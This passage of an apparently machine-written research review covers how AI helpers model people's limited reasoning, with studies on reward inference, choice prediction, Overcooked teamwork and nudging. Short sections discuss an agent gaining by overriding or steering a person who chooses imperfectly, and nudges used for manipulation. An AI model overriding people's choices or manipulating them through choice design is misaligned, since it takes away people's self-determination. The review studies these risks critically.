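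### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can in tasks where actions vary continuously, such as steering. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person behaves unusually at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which real people are unlikely to do.

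Under a further condition, the damage is limited. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

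The right-hand side is the average divergence between the two policies in the situations the person meets, so halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from the condition that both policies must satisfy, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that choices respond smoothly to rewards and never reverse. For example, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must not make them switch to vanilla.

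A search budget breaks this condition. In the tangled maze, a person with a budget of 3 takes the near exit however much the far one is worth, so no positive $c$ works and the guarantee doesn't hold. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of limit that a helper most needs to detect.

Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a pad. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed they were skilled pilots could infer that they were aiming for a pad closer to the middle. The error in the inferred pad position fell smoothly as the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards a network trained to imitate the players.

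This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the analysis assumes that perfect knowledge of the planner would identify that number. It leaves open Armstrong and Mindermann's question of how anyone could come to know the planner. It is also consistent with Chan and colleagues' warning, since mistaking a short-sighted person for a Boltzmann chooser is not a small error.

### Mistaken beliefs about the task

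The lunar pilots may have planned sensibly while believing that gravity was weaker than it was. Inverse rational control can infer such mistaken beliefs. It assumes that a person acts almost optimally given their beliefs about how the task works, and estimates those beliefs together with what the person values. By contrast, the model that Zhu and colleagues used to recover simulated users' forgetting rates lets memories fade but assumes that the users know the rules.

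Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. Opening a box reduces the animal's reward by 0.3 units, and each move reduces it by 0.2. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 at each time step, but the animal believes the probability is 0.2. It also thinks food disappears about twice as fast as it actually does.

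The program takes the lights and the animal's actions as input and alternates between two calculations until its estimates settle. It first works out what the animal probably believed at each moment, given the current estimates of the animal's assumptions and costs. It then adjusts those estimates to make the observed actions more likely. Wu and colleagues recovered both the false beliefs and the costs this way. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks with continuous movement, again with a simulated agent. In both cases the program was given the form of the task and had to estimate only the numbers.

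A person's choices don't always reveal their beliefs and costs separately. Suppose the person in the maze thinks the corridor leads to the far exit with probability $p$, and each step of search costs $k$. If the far exit is worth $F$, searching $n$ steps has a net value of $p(F - 6) - nk$. Halving both $p$ and $k$ halves this value but never changes its sign. A realist with $p = 0.5$ and $k = 0.4$ therefore makes the same choices as a pessimist with $p = 0.25$ and $k = 0.2$, whatever the maze's length or the prize, so a helper that can only watch can't tell them apart. A helper that can tell them the true odds can, because the pessimist will then search the tangled maze and the realist still won't.

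### Can resource rationality fill the gap?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the missing assumption. It suggests which errors to expect, whereas a list of known biases will leave some out and a learned planner has no such guidance. They say it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, unlike a preference for simplicity.

Assuming that people make the best use of limited resources solves part of the problem. It rules out the fourth row of the table, because such a person wouldn't pick the worst exit they can find. The second row becomes doubtful, because a person with nothing to gain has no reason to spend effort on searching, so any sign of a search counts against it. The third row remains possible, because someone who is rewarded for doing exactly what they do needs almost no thought to act perfectly, and so is fully resource-rational. To exclude that person,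 the modeller also has to restrict the rewards, for instance by assuming that people care about the exit and the length of the walk but not about each turn for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem for utility functions in general and suggest that preferences too hard to compute are less plausible, but a reward for one's usual behaviour is not hard to compute.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality and doubted it. They worried that biases might be optimal only in the environments where people evolved, and only for evolutionary goals, which differ from people's own. This concern matters less for habits that people learn within their lifetimes. But in studies of planning and gambling, people came close to the best use of their resources in some tasks and fell well short in others. A helper should therefore treat resource rationality as a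 starting assumption and revise it if a person's behaviour contradicts it.

### What people choose and what they would choose on reflection

Even a helper that has identified the limit correctly has to decide whether to serve the choice the person made or the one they would have made with more thought. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that when language models are trained on people's comparisons, a reward that fits the choices doesn't measure welfare without an account of how the choices came about.

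Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. They argue that resource rationality does this, and that it treats people as reasonable while forgiving their mistakes. On this view, choosing the near exit is strong evidence of what somebody wants if they took a long look at the map first, but weak evidence if they chose quickly.

Thinking longer may not give people one definite answer about what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons as they go, and sometimes cannot rank two options at all. Someone who has never weighed a pleasant walk against a bigger prize may have no hidden preference for an AI helper to find.

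The other difficulty is that a helper with a good model of someone's errors has a reason to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that maximises a person's inferred reward gains by taking control whenever the person chooses imperfectly. They tried to define overriding someone as putting them in situations where their own behaviour serves them badly, but that definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as overriding them. They admit that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination.

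In the maze, the helper can often avoid the conflict. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that the person prefers the far exit by 4 points and a 5% chance that they prefer the near exit by 4. Steering them to the far exit gains $0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 4 = 3.6$ on average. Marking the route and letting them choose gains 3.8, provided they then choose what they prefer. If the chance that they ignore the marks is above about one in twenty, steering scores higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to follow standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on, rather than decide by that calculation. Such standards could require it to show the route and do no more.

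## Domain knowledge, data needs and fidelity compared

Assumptions about how people think can save a helper a lot of data, but they may be false. Suppose that finding the far exit takes between one and ten steps of search, depending on the maze, and that a person takes it whenever the search fits their budget. A modeller who assumes such a budget has one number to estimate and needs only four well-chosen mazes, because each of the person's choices rules out about half of the remaining budgets. Without any assumption about how search length matters, the modeller has to watch the person in all ten kinds of maze.

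Suppose corridors of nine and ten steps are brightly lit, and a person with a budget of five searches them anyway. The record of all ten mazes will include these searches, but the budget model will get at least some of the mazes wrong however many choices the modeller collects.

Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

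Noise is the part of behaviour that no model can predict. Variance is the error from learning from a limited sample, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Bias comes from false assumptions, and more data does not reduce it. This is why, as Ho and Griffiths observed, models with well-chosen assumptions tend to predict better when data is scarce, while flexible models tend to do better when it is plentiful.

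### A merge in simulated traffic

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), tested this in a driving simulation. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left, and a human driver is coming up behind. The robot does best if it merges in front of the person, who will slow down to make room. If it lets the person pass first, it loses time.

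The goal-based model assumes that the person knows the robot's plan $u_R$ and responds with the plan that earns the most reward:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \operatorname{argmax}_{u_H} \sum_t \theta \cdot \phi(x_t, u_{H,t}, u_{R,t}).$$

Here $x_t$ describes the positions and speeds of both cars. The function $\phi$ measures five things a driver might care about: distance from the other car, position in the lane, progress, smooth driving and staying on the road. The robot only has to learn the weights $\theta$, which set how much each one matters. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the person's plan from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. With either model, the robot plans five steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. Another robot had no model of the person and learned by trial and error which of its actions worked well.

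Both human models started with data from the simulated person driving alone. The table shows what happened as they received more.

| Model of the person | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | Robot driving near the person at constant speed | Merges in front from the start, and improves |
| Black box | The same | Lets the person pass, and does not improve |
| Black box | The robot's own attempts | Lets the person pass, and does not improve |
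| Black box | The robot's own attempts and an ideal robot's, about ten times as much data | Earns about as much as the goal-based robot |
| None | Several orders of magnitude more | Never earns as much |

In the third row, the black-box robot's initial model doesn't include the effect of its movements on the person, so it waits. It therefore never observes anyone making room, and its model never changes. The goal-based robot avoids this problem because its model already assumes that the person wants to avoid collisions, which implies that the person will brake.

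Swamy and colleagues got around this problem with idealised exploration, giving the network data from a robot that already knew exactly how the person would react. No real designer could do this, although recordings of human drivers merging might serve instead. Even then the match was only approximate, since this robot on average still let the person pass before merging.

The test favoured the goal-based model because the simulated person cared about exactly the five things in the model and could actually read the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues also point out that without a suitable starting point and some evidence of influence in the data, the goal-based robot could have got stuck in the same way.

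### Wrong predictions that improved the driving

They then changed the simulated person in eight ways that broke the model's assumptions. For example, one driver had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, another panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot did better at first in every case they plotted. With enough data, the black-box robot caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

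This was surprising, because the black-box robot had learned from the altered drivers and the goal-based robot's assumptions about them were false. The explanation is that the robot's planner looked only five steps ahead. In an invented example, merging in front of the aggressive driver loses the robot 2 points over the next five steps and gains it 6 points after that. A robot with an accurate model of the driver predicts only the loss, so it waits and earns nothing. The goal-based robot wrongly expects the driver to slow down and predicts a gain of 1 point within five steps. It merges and ends up 4 points ahead, because the error in its human model cancels the error in its planning.

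A designer can't count on such luck, because the same false prediction would have been disastrous if the merge had led to a crash on the sixth step. Swamy and colleagues had abandoned an earlier task, in which the robot approached from behind to make the person move over, because almost any prediction led to the right plan. They expect that black-box models will usually perform better in the end, given enough data of the right kind.

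A model can also perform a task well but predict people's choices in it poorly. *S1CogBench* (2026) tested open language models on a planning task in which players reveal hidden rewards before choosing a route. Qwen earned more than the other models, but predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess would.

The goal-based robot also performed better when Swamy and colleagues trained it on the original driver and tested it on altered ones, particularly the slower drivers, the aggressive one and the one with blind spots. All the drivers in these experiments were simulated, so the results show how a model's errors can interact with a planner, but not how far real drivers depart from the model.

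### Theories as a substitute for data

Psychologists have far more data on choices between gambles than on drivers making room for robots. In a 2015 competition, entrants received people's choices in 90 problems, each offering two gambles, and had to predict how many people would pick each gamble in new problems. A standard neural network missed the true share by about 27 percentage points, a squared error of 0.074. A psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) missed by about 10 points, a squared error of 0.0099. It predicts that a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

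$$(BEV_A - BEV_B) + (ST_A - ST_B) + e > 0,$$

where $BEV$ is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value and $e$ is random error. The term $ST$ covers four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used this theory to make up for the missing data. They generated about 100,000 new problems and trained a network on BEAST's predictions for them. They then adjusted the network slightly to fit the small set of human choices. Its error on the competition's test problems was 0.0053, about half of BEAST's.

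The choices13k dataset, which contains 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems, was collected to test how long the advantage of a theory-based starting point lasts. One network was trained from scratch and another from that starting point, both on growing shares of the data.

| Share of training data | Problems, roughly | Reduction in squared error from the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
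| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

The theory more than halved the error with 100 problems and made almost no difference with 10,000. The bias–variance account predicts this pattern when the theory is roughly right and the network can correct it.

A poor theory helps much less. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a second competition, held in 2018. Each model was scored by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. If single choices vary around the group average with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ people has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/n$, so a model with squared error $E$ predicts about as well as the average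 of $\sigma^2/E$ people. With a typical variance of 0.15, a model with an error of 0.01 matches the average of 15 people.

The winning entry gave a machine-learning system both BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind them, and was as useful as observing 23.7 people. A purely psychological model came second with 22.7. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2. On problems where people got no feedback, BEAST alone was as useful as observing 15.2 people, and the best version of prospect theory 7.2. A rule of thumb called the priority heuristic scored 0.57, so it was less useful to a designer than observing one person.

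### What large datasets changed

With choices13k, researchers could let a computer search for better theories. In prospect theory, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a possible payoff, $p_i$ its probability, $u$ how much the person values it, and $\pi$ how much weight they give the probability. Expected utility theory is the case where $\pi(p) = p$. Psychologists had proposed shapes for these curves by hand. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had neural networks find the best ones, then relaxed the theory's constraints in stages. With all the data, a network with no constraints predicted better than every existing theory. As Ho and Griffiths note, however, a mixture of classic theories did equally well and reached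 high accuracy with far less data. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* adds that the mixture depends on details of each gamble, such as its largest and smallest payoffs.

The size of the dataset did not guarantee that models trained on it would generalize to other data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub et al., 2024) compared networks trained on choices13k, which was collected from online participants, with networks trained on data from laboratory participants in the 2015 competition.

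| Human training data | Started from BEAST | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Laboratory, with added noise | Yes | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |
| Online | Yes | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Online | No | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |

Each network did much worse on the other group. Online participants chose less consistently, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues explained more than half of the difference between the two groups (second row) by assuming that some online participants guess and the rest make noisier decisions. The last two rows show another benefit of theory. The network that started from BEAST transferred better to the laboratory, even though it had the whole online dataset to learn from.

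### Choice prediction in 2025 and 2026

The unconstrained network is no longer the best predictor of risky choice. In the journal version of their study, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning combination of BEAST and machine learning on two large datasets. It predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it was not trained on.

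A broader test came in October 2026. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from a few established ideas about memory and fitted it to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. At each step it updates a memory $H$:

$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\text{diag}(\alpha_t) + \text{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting, and $\beta_t$ controls the speed of learning. The cue $k_t$ determines where the model stores new information, and $v_t$ is the difference between the model's input and its memory's prediction. The model stacks several of these memories.

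CORE predicted choices in new sessions better than a comparable standard network in all 62 studies. It also predicted them better than Centaur in 47 of the studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. When Binz and Schulz simulated whole experiments, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, compared with 42 without forgetting. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

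Assumptions about the mind can therefore improve prediction even when there are millions of choices to learn from. But CORE's assumptions are very general, and it learns the details of forgetting from the data. Binz and Schulz did not show that CORE would work with less data.

Narrower theories still predict behaviour less accurately than neural networks in some tasks. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) studied how people choose between exploring an uncertain option and taking a familiar one. On a measure where 0 means no better than a null model, the usual psychological model scored 0.22 and seven kinds of neural network scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The psychological model had so few parameters that it treated regular patterns as noise. In a task of the same kind, however, *S1CogBench* found that a simple learning rule fitted to 25 people predicted other people's behaviour slightly better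 than the best of seven open models.

Savings in data can also disappear when real people replace simulated ones. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tested a psychologically structured model with between 10 and 100 training examples. When the decision-makers were simulated, the model reached high accuracy with fewer examples than standard methods. With real participants, it was about as accurate as logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. Simulated people often follow the kind of rule the model assumes, so tests on them overstate how useful its assumptions are.

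### A reported gain from chess textbooks

In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess by 25%*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) report that domain knowledge greatly improved the prediction of players' moves. They wrote programs to track 16 aspects of opening play described in chess textbooks, such as control of the centre and early castling. They then trained simple classifiers on 5,000 games between players rated 1200 to 1600. The classifiers scored 80% to 84%, against 47% to 53% for Maia.

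The classifiers predicted whether a player had made a given move, on data balanced so that half the answers were yes and random guessing would score 50%. Maia's figures are close to 50%, but they are also close to how often it predicts the exact move out of all the legal ones, which suggests that the comparison mixes two different measures. In a position with 30 legal moves, a classifier with 82% accuracy on both played and unplayed moves would wrongly accept about five of the 29 unplayed moves, so it could not identify which move to expect.

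Skidanov and colleagues also tried to predict how likely each move was, which is closer to what a helper needs, but could not match Maia. Their study shows that textbook knowledge helps a simple program recognise plausible opening moves from a modest number of games. It does not establish a 25% gain in predicting which move a person will play.

### Human data and computing

A model can need little human data and still take a lot of work to build, as in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026). In one of the paper's tasks, people see a few numbers from a hidden rule and judge which others the rule would produce. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, for example, most would accept 20 but not 53. The researchers started with a theory that uses Bayes' theorem to weigh 5,084 possible rules. They trained a network on 100,000 artificial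 examples from the theory, then on human judgements about just 178 sets of numbers.

| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The theory itself | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Network trained on the theory only | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Network trained on human data only | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The combined model did best because it could depart from the theory where people do. For example, given the numbers 66 and 78, the theory favours multiples of 6, a pattern most people miss. Generating the artificial examples required only computing time, and the trained network produces an answer in one pass without weighing thousands of rules.

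Fuchs and colleagues warn that models of limited resources can need many samples, so it matters where the samples come from. The simulated typists and readers described earlier can be trained without human participants. But a robot that learns to merge by trial and error on a real road needs another driver for every attempt, and its early mistakes could injure that driver.

Building models also takes labour, which language models may reduce. GeCCo, a 2025 system described by Oh and Gobet, uses a language model to write candidate theories of behaviour as short programs. The resulting models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-built models, and researchers could read them.

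A model can predict behaviour accurately and still have low fidelity. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained networks on simulated players who chose among four options and learned from rewards. A network that saw the rewards gave the players' actual choices a typical probability of 68%. One that never saw them gave 62%, far above the 25% of a random guess, because past choices strongly predict the next one. But this second network could not predict how a player would respond if someone changed the rewards.

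The table compares the main model families on the domain knowledge and data they need and on the four levels of fidelity. "Good" means the model came close to the human results, "mixed" means it got only some cases right or only the direction of an effect, and "poor" means it missed the main pattern. A blank means none of the studies described above tested that level directly on people. The ratings are rough and come from different tasks, so they should not be used to rank the families.

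| Family | What the modeller supplies | Human data | Computing | Choices | Errors | Time and effort | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | Options and possible goals | Little | Low for one choice, high for long plans | Mixed | Poor | | Poor |
| Habit adjusted by value | Values and a default policy | None for a uniform default, millions of games for a learned one | Moderate | Good | | Mixed | |
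| Rules of thumb and cognitive architectures | Rules and task knowledge, mostly by hand | Little or none | Low | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor |
| Value of computation | Possible steps of thought and their costs | Little | High | | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Limited search | A planning procedure | Moderate | Moderate | Good | | Mixed | Mixed |
| Limited memory and attention | A simulated task, a reward and the form of each limit | Little | High | | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
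| Networks trained on behaviour | A format for the records | Up to millions of choices or games | High to train, low to use | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Language models without such training | A description of the task | None | Very high to train, moderate to use | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | |
| Theory combined with human data | A theory that already predicts fairly well | From about 100 problems to millions of choices | Moderate to high | Good | Mixed | | Good |

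## Acting on the model in assistance and teamwork

An accurate model of a person helps an agent only if it leads the agent to act better. In the driving simulation, a false prediction about the driver sometimes improved the robot's merging, and the assistant that reminds forgetful users has worked only with simulated people. Researchers have to pair real people with several agents and compare the results to find out whether a better model of human limits makes an agent a better partner.

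### Cooking with a stranger

Many of these comparisons use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players move around a small kitchen one square at a time. They put onins in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both players receive the same points for each delivery. The kitchen's layout determines how they have to cooperate. In one standard layout, Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. In another, Coordination Ring, they share a narrow loop and block each other unless they move in the same direction.

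Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This amounts to assuming that the partner plays perfectly and shares all of the agent's habits. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that self-play agents in Coordination Ring scored 287 on average with copies of themselves, but only 41 with agents trained in the same way from a different random start. This may happen, for example, because one agent has learned to go round clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

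In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a network that imitated recorded human players, instead of with copies of themselves. These agents did better with real people than self-play agents did. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues used a method called fictitious co-play, which needs no human recordings. They trained a group of self-play agents from different random starts, kept earlier, less skilled versions of each one, and then trained a new agent to play well with the whole group. The new agent scored higher with people than an agent that had practised with a human model, apparently because it had practised with a wider range of partners.

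### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Most later work has followed Strouse and colleagues in widening the range of partners. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorted artificial partners into $K$ types of strategy and had their agent work out a new partner's type during the game. After each of the partner's actions, the agent updates its weight $w_c$ on each type $c$:

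$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\,e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The loss $\ell_c$ is large if the action was unlikely under type $c$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights respond. The term $\alpha/K$ keeps every weight above zero. With four types and $\alpha = 0.1$, every type keeps a weight of at least 0.025, so the agent can still recognise a partner who changes strategy. In a simulation that swapped the partner halfway through, a version without this term failed to adjust and earned less.

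Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an agent to recognise good teamwork as it develops and to steer the team towards it. In a kitchen where food passes along a chain of steps, ten people averaged 251.4 points with this agent, 217.0 with one trained to handle varied partners, and 173.7 with one trained on partners from a generative model. The other 20 participants played in teams of two people and one agent, and in one of three kitchens their teams also did significantly better with the new agent. In total, 4 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

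Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent was paired with people in two kitchens where it had never trained, although four of the five agents it was compared with had trained there.

| Study | People | Rival agents | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 119 | 2 | Higher team score than both |
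| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 2 | Significantly higher in 4 of 12 comparisons |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 6 | Highest score in all five kitchens, fewest collisions per delivery |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 5 | Highest average score across two kitchens |

None of the four agents models limited effort. Zhang and colleagues' agent comes closest, because its internal state carries information about its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent puts its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is competent, since the partner will probably add another. With a weaker partner, it tends to finish the soup in the other pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked. But skill is different from effort, because a skilled player who is saving effort would play better if the stakes rose, while a beginner might not.

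The experiments also removed some of the time pressure that makes effort matter. Sheng and Paleja's game waits until every player has moved. Li and colleagues slowed their agents down because people make only three or four moves in the time the game allows for ten. These studies are good evidence that practice with varied partners produces better teammates, but they don't show whether a model of effort would produce even better ones.

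### People who watch what the AI does

One human study, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), does build in a limit on reasoning. It uses a grid with two stars and two triangles. The person can reach one of each, and the AI can reach the other two. They score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. They can't talk, so each has to guess the other's goal from its moves.

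The model of the person is a version of level-1 reasoning. The person assumes that the AI moves as an ordinary player would who ignored everyone else, and infers its goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$B(g \mid \text{moves}) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g),$$

where $\lambda(g)$ is the person's initial belief and $\pi$ is the ordinary player's policy. Suppose an ordinary player makes a certain move with probability 0.6 when heading for the star and 0.2 when heading for the triangle. If the person starts with even odds, one such move raises their belief in the star to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9.

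The researchers learned $\pi$ from 190 people. It predicted 79% of the moves of new players in the same experiment and 73% in a later one. Assuming that players take the shortest path predicted only 45% of moves in the first experiment. The researchers then trained one agent for a partner who ignores the AI and another for a partner who infers the AI's goal. The table gives each agent's average score with simulated partners.

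| Simulated partner | Agent built for a partner who ignores it | Agent built for a partner who infers its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.657 | 0.768 |

Each simulated partner scores highest with the agent built for it, so the second agent is an improvement only if people actually watch the AI. The final experiment had 400 people in five groups. The agent built for partners who infer its goal did significantly better than the other four, which included agents trained with self-play and fictitious co-play. The fictitious co-play agent and the agent trained with a plain imitation of people did about equally well.

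This is the most direct evidence that an AI with a better model of how people reason is a better partner, though it comes from one simple game. People also had trouble inferring the AI's goal from its moves. When they watched an agent that took the shortest path, they identified which of two goals it was pursuing only 55% to 60% of the time. They did much better when the agent chose moves that revealed its goal.

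Understanding a partner can matter more than skill at the task. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated chess teams in which Maia, a network that imitates human players, stood in for the person. Its teammate was an engine of similar strength, and a manager chose between their moves when they disagreed. With a draw counted as half a win, Maia alone scored 0.40. The team scored 0.50 when a very strong chess engine was the manager, though that engine alone would have scored 0.94. The team scored 0.54 with a manager that had learned only from game results and chose without access to the proposed moves.

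The likely reason is that the strong engine evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. An assistant makes the same mistake if it recommends a clever first step to somebody who can't follow it up. But when the machine was much stronger than Maia, neither manager could do better than the machine playing alone.

### Making useful information cheap

An agent can also help by changing how much effort a good decision takes. Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths worked out how to do this in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, published in 2023. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Their theory builds on the value of computation. It treats a nudge as a change to the problem of how to decide, for instance by showing some facts at the start or making them easier to look up. A model of how people spend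 effort then predicts what they will examine and choose, so a program can search for the best nudge. One way to write its aim is

$$\nu^* = \operatorname{argmax}_\nu\; \mathbb{E}[U(a_\nu)] - w\,\mathbb{E}[\text{effort}_\nu],$$

where $a_\nu$ is what the person chooses under nudge $\nu$, $U$ is what the choice is worth to them, and $w$ is how much weight the designer gives to their effort.

The person in the earlier example gives a corridor an even chance of leading to the far exit. Searching it takes 0.4 units of effort per step, so the person searches only if that takes fewer than five steps. Suppose a helper has enough paint to mark four steps of one corridor. The paint makes those steps effortless to trace but doesn't show where the corridor leads.

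| Maze | Steps | Searches without paint | Searches with paint | Gain in exit value | Gain after counting effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Tangled | 8 | No | Yes | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Very tangled | 14 | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Painting the maze with the longest search has no effect, because ten steps are still too many. A helper that values only which exit the person reaches should paint the tangled maze, while one that gives effort its full weight should paint the open maze, where the person would have succeeded anyway but can now do so without any work. The best choice switches at $w \approx 0.83$.

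Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths tested their theory with people who had to uncover hidden values before choosing. The model accounted for the effects of default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. The researchers then used the model to design nudges by automatically choosing which values to show or make cheaper to uncover. These nudges improved people's decisions more than nudges based on simpler, intuitive rules. However, the experimenters knew what each option was worth to the participants, which an assistant outside the laboratory would have to infer. If it inferred wrongly, it could make it easier for the person to find something they don't want.

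A more serious objection is that the same method can steer people towards what somebody else wants, because $U$ need not be the person's own utility. Suppose the owner of the open maze earns a commission whenever a visitor takes the near exit. If the owner adds four bends to the corridor, the search takes six steps instead of two, its net value falls to −0.4, and the visitor stops looking. The owner hasn't lied or closed an exit. A better model of human effort would make such manipulation more precise.

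Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, reply to such worries that no presentation is neutral. Some exit has to be easier to see than the others, so a designer might as well make it the one that serves people best. They are right, but their argument justifies only nudges that do serve people. The formal method at least requires the designer to write down whose utility the program maximises, and an outsider could check whether the nudge brings people's choices closer to those they would make with all the information in plain view. The painted corridor passes this test, but the extra bends don't. The test offers little protection, though, if the company that runs the assistant doesn't let anyone carry it out.

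### Advice when time is short

Advice from an AI can save effort, but checking it takes time. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues treated an AI's suggestion as an anchor. If people stay close to an anchor because they stop adjusting early, they should follow wrong suggestions less when they have longer to decide. The first experiment confirmed this.

Time is usually limited, so Rastogi and colleagues next gave people more time for cases where the AI had low confidence. Suppose somebody has 100 seconds for ten cases, and a proper check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors. The AI is right 95% of the time on five cases and 60% of the time on the other five. Splitting the time evenly leaves ten seconds per case, which is too short for a proper check. Checking only the five confident cases would catch 0.2 errors on average, while checking only the five doubtful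 ones would catch 1.6. In the second experiment, allocating time in this way and explaining the allocation improved decisions when the AI was unsure and wrong. The method depends on the AI's confidence closely matching its accuracy, since people will spend little time on cases where it is confident but wrong.

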